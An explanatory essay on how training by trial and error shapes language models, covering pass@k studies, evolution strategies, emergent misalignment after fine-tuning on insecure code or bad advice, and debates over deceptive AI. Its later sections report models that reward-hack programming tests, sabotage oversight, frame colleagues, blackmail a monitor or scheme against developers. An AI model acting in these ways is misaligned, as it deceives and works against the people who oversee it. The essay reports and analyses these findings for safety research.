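If training can only strengthen answers that the model already produces, it may add no new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

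Whether a trained model outperforms its base model can depend on how many attempts each gets per problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model still solves only one.

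Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tests, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning made correct answers more likely but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation from a stronger model could widen that range.

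A model that makes many attempts at a mathematics problem might reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. In programming, an answer had to pass a set of tests, which is almost impossible to do by luck.

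*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model when training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. The order may matter because, by the formula p(1 − p), the average push is greatest at p = 0.5 and almost vanishes when successes are very rare. If practice on easier problems raises p on a hard one from 0.00001 to 0.05, the hard problem starts to provide useful feedback.

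The dispute depends partly on what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random words would eventually form a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so every model can in principle solve every problem. To avoid this, they compare models using at most about a thousand attempts. But someone who lets a model try only once would probably call a rise in its success rate from 0.1% to 90% a new ability.

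The mathematics of policy gradients does not prevent new abilities either. It limits which answers can provide feedback, but the resulting weight changes also affect answers to all other questions. Training on one problem can therefore raise the probability of a correct answer that the model has never sampled. Yue and colleagues provide good evidence that this seldom happened in the training runs they studied. They limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest training at a larger scale and letting models interact with an environment over several turns.

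### What happens when the rules change

Changing the task makes it easier to measure how training affects answers that nobody scored. In Chu and colleagues' card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions stated the new rule. In a second task, the model navigated streets using directions such as "north" during training and "left" or "right" in the test.

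The researchers started both methods from the same briefly fine-tuned model and gave them equal amounts of computation. The table shows the results under the changed rules, as the percentage of games solved for cards and the percentage of correct steps for navigation.

| Task | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | More fine-tuning on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
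| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation described in words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Changes in appearance had similar effects. After training on routes in New York, the model was tested on other cities. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate there from 16.7% to 77.8%, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%. So the model that learned by trial and error generalised better than the one given the right answers. One would expect the opposite if trial and error produced only narrow tricks.

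The experiments don't show that this holds in general. Fine-tuning on the picture version of the card game did badly even under the original rules, and ten further attempts with different settings did not fix this. The gains from reinforcement learning on the card game were also small, and they depended on letting the model revise its answer after reading the checker's comments. The improvement was about 6 percentage points with ten rounds but only 0.5 with one. Reinforcement learning also did not rescue a model that had already had too much fine-tuning, which kept following the training rule.

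*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, but looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples. It also notes that distillation can match or surpass reinforcement learning in some cases, particularly for small models. This suggests that the choice of demonstrations matters as well as the kind of feedback. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already tends to give, while demonstrations written by someone else may require larger changes to the model.

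### Many attempts at one question

Trial and error can also happen after training, when a model produces many answers to a user's question and a program selects one. If the answers can be checked automatically, as computer code can with tests, the system can keep sampling until one passes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, fifty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one correct answer.

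Without a checker, the system can take the most common answer. This works if correct answers match while errors are scattered. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and never gives any particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will nearly always be the most common among fifty samples. This method usually won't help on a problem the model gets right 2% of the time, because some wrong answer is likely to be more common.

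The proposal claim is true of this process. So is the feedback claim when there is a checker, unless the checker returns comments that the model can use in its next attempt. But the weights stay the same, so one success does not make the next more likely unless the answer is used in training. Thorndike's cats escaped faster with practice, whereas a model that only samples and checks needs just as many attempts the next time.

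### Random changes to billions of weights

Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, try out random changes to the weights themselves, whereas reinforcement learning tries out answers and calculates how to change the weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied an evolution strategy to language models with up to eight billion weights. At each step they made 30 copies of the model, added a small random number to every weight in each copy, and scored the copies on a set of problems. They then changed the original model by a weighted average of the 30 sets of random changes, counting a set positively if its copy scored above the group's average and negatively if it scored below.

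The claims about proposals and feedback both hold here, for the weights as well as the answers. There is no backpropagation, and each copy returns only its score.

The test task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A model with seven billion weights solved 31.2% of the problems before training, 66.8% after training with evolution strategies, and between 52.8% and 55.1% after training with GRPO or PPO, another policy-gradient method. The smallest model started at 0.1%. Evolution strategies raised that to 14.4%, while the policy-gradient methods raised it to 0.5% at most, as one would expect when successes are so rare.

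These results seem to contradict the theory that random changes become hopelessly inefficient as the number of weights grows. Even more surprisingly, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that for much of a training run, all 30 copies can score worse than the original, yet combining these trials keeps improving it.

Suppose the original model solves 60% of the problems, one randomly changed copy solves 58% and another solves 56%. Both copies are worse because large random changes damage the model, but the method still moves the original's weights towards the better copy and away from the worse one. In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes of this kind all have nearly the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of damage. The remaining difference between the scores indicates which direction is better.

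Moving towards the best of the 30 copies and ignoring the rest also improved the model, but less than the weighted average did. Even this method also learns from the failures, so "try many changes and keep the best" describes it poorly. Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the original, but training progressed more slowly. Scores jump irregularly when the weights change slightly, and these jumps hid the small real differences between copies.

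### Why the number of weights matters so little

Dailey and colleagues explain the efficiency by splitting each update into a useful part along the gradient and a useless part at right angles to it. In the simplest version of their model, a step of size α moves the weights by α along the gradient on average, and by about α√(n/N) sideways, where n is the number of weights and N the number of copies. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times as long as the useful movement.

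Sideways movement does harm only if the score curves downwards in those directions. If G is the steepness of the gradient and T is the curvature added up over all directions, the expected improvement is roughly

α × G − α² × T / (2N).

With the best choice of α, this equals N × G² / (2T). A gradient step in a direction with curvature c can achieve G² / (2c). If all n directions have curvature c, then T = n × c, and the random method achieves only N/n as much as the gradient step. For 30 copies and seven billion weights, that is about one part in 230 million. Random search is known to become less efficient in this way as the number of dimensions grows. But if only 300 directions have curvature c and the rest are flat, then T = 300 × c, and 30 copies achieve about a tenth as much as the gradient step, regardless of the total number of weights.

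A pretrained model seems to be closer to the second case. Qiu and colleagues offered this only as a conjecture, but some independent evidence supports it. Earlier work showed that fine-tuning often succeeds even when changes to the weights are restricted to a small, randomly chosen subspace, and Morris and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model could learn mathematical reasoning tasks by updating just 13 parameters. In Dailey and colleagues' own experiments with small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per step stopped growing at about 30 copies, as their formula predicts once the sideways movement does little harm.

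Some researchers disagree. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models, and argues that the search must take place in a small space containing task-relevant directions. It builds such a space from descent directions. Both sides accept that few directions matter, but they differ on whether those directions must be identified before the search starts. The successful runs on Countdown and Sudoku show that this isn't always necessary, though results on two puzzle tasks are weak evidence about harder ones.

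Training from scratch needs far more trials. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called EGGROLL that makes large numbers of copies practical. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights normally needs about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL multiplies a random column by a random row, which needs only 8,192. Each change is very restricted, but averaging over many copies removes that restriction. Kaya and Hashemi calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) that, for tables of this size, the shortcut increases the random variation in the update by only about 0.1%, at least where the score changes roughly linearly with the weights.

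Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights to predict text character by character, using up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per step. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per character, against 3.58 for a model of a different design trained with backpropagation and SGD. Because the designs differed, this does not show that evolution strategies are the better training method. They found that pretraining required these large populations. They also proved that with many weights and sufficiently small random changes, the average update approaches the gradient, which agrees with Whitelam and colleagues' result for mutation and selection.

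### Guessing near a good solution

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) went back to guess and check. They made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a pretrained model in parallel, so no guess built on an earlier one. They scored each copy on a small set of training problems, kept the best 50, and answered new problems by taking a vote among those copies' outputs. With equal training compute, this method mostly matched or outperformed PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights.

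The comparison gives guessing an advantage, because the PPO and GRPO models usually gave a single answer while guessing combined the votes of 50 models. On Countdown, 2,000 guesses and a vote among the best 50 brought one seven-billion-weight model to 70%. When the models trained with the other three methods also voted, they reached about 79%. A single guessed model did much worse than the vote.

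Guessing works because good models are common near the pretrained one. If one random change in 100 improves the score by five percentage points, 5,000 guesses will find about 50 such improvements, however many weights the model has. Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improve the score rises with model size. Guessing did not improve a very small language model, and accuracy stayed near zero for models without pretraining.

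A small experiment suggests that varied pretraining data surrounds a network's weights with alternatives that are each good at particular tasks. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves, then tested random variations of it on a straight line. Without pretraining, small changes hardly affected the predictions. After pretraining on waves, lines and other shapes, the variations continued the line in many different ways, and some were nearly right. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already so good that random changes didn't improve it. Nearby weights seem to be specialised in language models too, where changes that helped with one task often harmed others.

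Some of these specialists had learned very little. On GSM8K, a model with three billion weights reached 86.7% after guessing and voting. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong. Some of the gains from GRPO also came from better formatting. Gan and Isola see their results as consistent with the view that later training selects or sharpens skills that pretraining has already produced, which supports Yue and colleagues' side of the dispute. They leave open how far guessing can go beyond the base model's abilities, since the gains levelled off with more guesses and larger models.

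### The search for training methods

Researchers use trial and error to decide how to train a model. Simon and colleagues say that training methods were found largely in this way and that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning. They compare this to early aviation, where engineers built working aeroplanes by experimenting and imitating nature, and aerodynamic theory then helped to improve the designs.

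Each trial in this outer loop is a whole training run. Qiu and colleagues tried several combinations of two settings for every model they trained with PPO or GRPO, and kept the best. The proposal claim is true here in Barto's sense, because nobody fully knows the result of a run in advance. But the guesses are well informed, and scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as models and data grow, help engineers decide how to allocate computing power. The feedback claim is only partly true, since researchers can inspect the whole course of a run as well as its final score. They usually lack a gradient, because choices such as which of two architectures to use are discrete.

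Researchers normally score recipes on held-out examples, so this search selects directly for generalisation. The counting bound limits how much the winning recipe's measured error is likely to understate its true error. If someone compares 1,000 recipes fixed in advance on 10,000 independent held-out examples, there is a 99% probability that the winner's true error is at most about 2.4 percentage points higher than its measured error. In practice, researchers choose new recipes based on earlier results on the same examples, so this guarantee no longer applies.

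## Does training strengthen only the behaviour that was rewarded?

Developers who train a model to do one thing also need to know what else will change. In the simplest trial-and-error account, a rewarded act becomes more common and everything else stays roughly the same. This is the content claim applied to behaviour. It holds for Turing's pleasure-pain machine, which recorded each choice in a separate entry. But a neural network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so training it on one answer can change others.

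The predictor with two weights shows how training on one example can change the prediction for another. Starting from weights of zero, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 on the inputs (1, 2) and the target 5 moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The prediction for (0, 1), which was not in the training data, rises from 0 to 1, while the prediction for (2, −1) stays at 0. The change equals the learning rate times the error times the overlap between the two inputs, which we get by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The overlap with (1, 2) is 2 for (0, 1) and 0 for (2, −1). In a deep network, the effect of a small step depends on the overlap between two gradients instead. We can't judge that overlap from the wording of two questions, so we need experiments to find out how much training on one changes the answer to the other.

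### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. Afterwards, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that advised users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to broadly harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

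The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Most answers were still acceptable.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control data sets on which Betley and colleagues also trained models. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second is more informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code as in the main experiment. Betley and colleagues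 suggested that the user's request explains the flawed code without any malicious intent, an explanation that isn't available when the user didn't ask for flaws.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same kind of spread from other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised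 its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Training on scores alone can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. The grader supplied only scores and no texts to imitate, which rules out one explanation of the earlier results, that the model had merely picked up a malicious tone from its training texts. So training can fit the feedback claim exactly and still contradict the content claim.

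Later results for the teaching control are mixed. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the questions, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, on both kinds of data and found no advantage for the teaching version, which led to 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the ordinary insecure code. The stated purpose of an act can change how widely training on it generalises, but not reliably in every model.

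### The same answers with a different instruction

If the purpose matters, developers might be able to limit the spread by supplying one. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to every training example, then removes it when the model is used. The first test used mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every example carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

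To limit emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. It greatly reduced the spread of misalignment from insecure code, from examples of cheating on tasks, and from harmless examples in which the assistant expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the instruction, training on even the harmless examples caused some misalignment. The instruction's content mattered, since a similarly worded one that said only that the model writes code for users didn't help.

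Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. This fits the arithmetic of learning from examples, where the push towards a word shrinks as its probability rises. If the model would write a flawed line with probability 0.1 after a neutral instruction and 0.7 after one that announces flawed code, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.3. A toy experiment by Wichers and colleagues, in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this. The training favoured playful, brief answers. Training with an instruction to be brief made the model almost as playful as training without it, but hardly any briefer. In some cases the instruction produced more of a trait than training favoured, and training then reduced the trait.

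However, a smaller push can't be the full explanation, because inoculated models still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed. They had learned the narrow habit without most of the broad one. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because their instruction described malice in general rather than flawed code.

Inoculation has not always removed the broad habit either. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, inoculated in this way, gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking or honest. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another test, they inoculated models with an instruction to lie about trivia. When given the instruction again, models trained on their own lies gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for models trained on another model's lies. Inoculation seems to tie much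 of the unwanted behaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing it.

### Cheating on programming tasks

Reinforcement learning can teach bad behaviour by accident. A programming task may come with tests that a program can pass without solving the problem, for instance by exiting before the tests run. Researchers call exploiting such a flaw reward hacking. If training strengthens only the behaviour that was rewarded, a model that discovers such a trick will use it more often and otherwise stay the same.

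MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that rewarding one behaviour can have much wider effects. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat on vulnerable programming tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine oversight. When the training instructions called the cheating acceptable, the models still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

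Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct solution would fail, and told the model about possible tricks. The model's misalignment score rose as it learned to cheat. The score combined ten measures, including whether the model would frame a human colleague for an offence or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. When they added a sentence saying that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, models that cheated scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

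Jose and Stastny then tried to convey the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented articles that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards, the model praised reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the articles. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. The articles themselves may explain some of the difference, because they raised one of the ten measures before any cheating, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that measure out.

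Invented articles did work when they created a new association. A model trained on articles that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views adopted those views once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny think it is harder to override an association the model already has, such as the one between cheating and bad character. If they are right, the effect of rewarding an act depends on what earlier training had connected with it.

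Other attempts to reproduce the spread from reward hacking have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights. Cheating was easy to produce, but misalignment was inconsistent. After training, one model with 32 billion weights framed a colleague in 27% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 1.2% of Betley and colleagues' questions. The largest model hardly changed. Jose and Stastny note that the institute's team also found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Wang and colleagues saw more deception and sabotage of oversight after reward hacking on real programming tasks, but no broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports no egregious misalignment. The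 wide spread that Anthropic reported may depend on its models or training methods, which outsiders can't inspect.

### Explanations for the spread

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to characters, or personas, that the model learned from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. One of them was most active on text associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. On this account, training on bad advice about cars makes the whole character that would give such advice more active.

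Nadaf tested a related idea by identifying the relevant activity before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers after descriptions of a reckless speaker and of a careful one, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. Blocking this difference throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equally large random part of the activity changed nothing. Blocking the difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it didn't separate the broad lesson from the narrow one.

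The strongest objection to the persona account is that misaligned behaviour spreads unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 test questions were to the training data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance grows. The correlations use averages for groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. When the researchers instead asked a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

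Distance in internal activity roughly approximates the overlap that governs a single training step. Nadaf measured that overlap more directly. The first step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code written for teaching. But a step on harmless chat pushed it even further, so the first step's overlap alone can't explain which data cause misalignment.

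Both accounts trace the spread to structure that existed before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that they could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from the original model's internal activity. They also tried different learning schedules to see if the model could learn the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, and found no strong example of this. If narrow solutions exist, training did not readily favour them. That counts against the selection claim, although the result that training favoured here was one nobody wanted.

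No experiment has yet settled which explanation is right. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and methods. They therefore trained eight open models on 13 data sets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, from deception to discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. They trained each combination of model and data set only once, so chance may account for some of the differences, but a single figure for "misalignment" clearly leaves out a lot of information. The results don't support the idea that narrow training simply turns a good model into an evil one.

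### Rewards from a judge who makes mistakes

How rewarded behaviour spreads matters for arguments about advanced AI, because a system may face situations that its developers could not include in training. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that training by trial and error is "slippery", meaning that rewards and penalties will probably not produce the aims that developers intend. In his main example, a person asks an AI system questions and rewards the answers that seem right.

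Suppose the judge is mistaken about 20 of 1,000 questions. A system that always answers honestly earns 980 rewards, while one that works out what the judge believes and says that earns all 1,000. The judge can't tell the two apart on the other 980 questions, where they give the same answers, but over a long training run the rewards favour the system that repeats the judge's beliefs.

This argument assumes that the judge is sometimes wrong, that the system learns a general rule for earning rewards, and that enough training will find the rule that earns the most. The second assumption requires the content claim to be false. A system that stored separate answers would learn 20 false statements, but it wouldn't learn to deceive people about anything else. The argument doesn't depend on the selection claim, because the honest rule and the deceptive one don't fit the rewards equally well. It doesn't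 really depend on trial and error either. If the same person wrote 1,000 model answers with the same 20 mistakes, training the system to imitate them would favour the same deceptive rule.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Predicting a person's mistakes is more complicated than answering honestly, so a network biased towards simple functions might learn the honest rule, with the 20 answers as exceptions. Karnofsky assumes very capable systems that will do whatever earns the best results in training, and developers who take no specific countermeasures. A weaker system, or one with a more careful judge, might never learn the deceptive rule.

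### Many motives for painting a barn

On If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and would most likely end up with a mixture of many such preferences. All of them lead to a red barn during training, but they would lead to different actions if the AI became much more intelligent or gained control over its surroundings.

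Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce. Humans did reproduce, but most never came to want as many children as possible, and few are eager to donate to sperm and egg banks. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, objects that such an analogy is not evidence and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The analogy is also loose, because evolution selects genes that build a brain, whereas training adjusts the network itself and can specify the desired output in billions of cases.

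The barn argument assumes that several motives fit the training equally well, that training won't reliably produce the intended one, and that the motives lead to different behaviour later. The first assumption resembles the fact that many networks fit the same examples. The third again requires the content claim to be false, because an AI that had learned only the particular strokes it made on this barn would have no motive to carry into a new setting. The selection claim would support the second assumption, because if training favours none of the motives that fit, it is unlikely to produce the intended one. But the second assumption could also be true because training favours a different motive.

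### Counting possible aims

The counting argument is the version that relies most heavily on the selection claim. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives its general form: there are many more Xs than Ys in some space, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In the AI case, the Xs are goals that would be bad for humans and the Ys are the few that would let us survive. Joe Carlsmith discussed such an argument in a report on scheming, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue others later. In that argument, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme must have one from a narrower range.

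Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose the small network with seven binary inputs trains on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. There are 2^64 ways to label the other 64, and only about one in 220 billion gets at least 58 right. From counting alone, we would expect about 50% accuracy on new inputs, but the architecture and gradient descent both make some functions more likely than others.

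This is a good objection to counting alone. It shows that the number of harmful aims is weak evidence of how likely they are, but not that training favours harmless ones. Defenders of the counting argument can also reply that researchers spent decades finding methods that generalise well, and could use held-out examples to see when they had failed. Nobody has such a test set for the aims of an AI more powerful than its overseers, and a serious failure might leave no chance to try again.

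Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI and rationality, also rejects the bare argument that we can't know which AI we'd get because countless different AIs would pass the same training. He argues that this leaves out the fact that deep networks tend to learn simple functions. He still considers alignment hard and the situation frightening. He worries that developers won't know which data would produce the behaviour they want, or will accidentally reward the wrong things, especially once AI systems train other AI systems on data that humans have no time to check.

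But the simplest aim that fits the training need not be the intended one. Langosco and colleagues showed this on a small scale by using reinforcement learning to train a program to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Going right had earned the same rewards in training as going for the coin would have, and it was apparently easier to learn. The selection claim isn't needed to explain this failure, because a training method that strongly and consistently favoured the simplest aim would make the same mistake every time.

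That also makes the mistake easier to correct than the counting argument suggests, if someone knows about it. Placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels means that "get the coin" earns more reward than "go right". Likewise, explaining why someone wants insecure code makes a model less likely to associate it with malice. But developers can only add the cases they think of. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained poison. All the poisoned recipes were for fish dishes. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip, and it did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.
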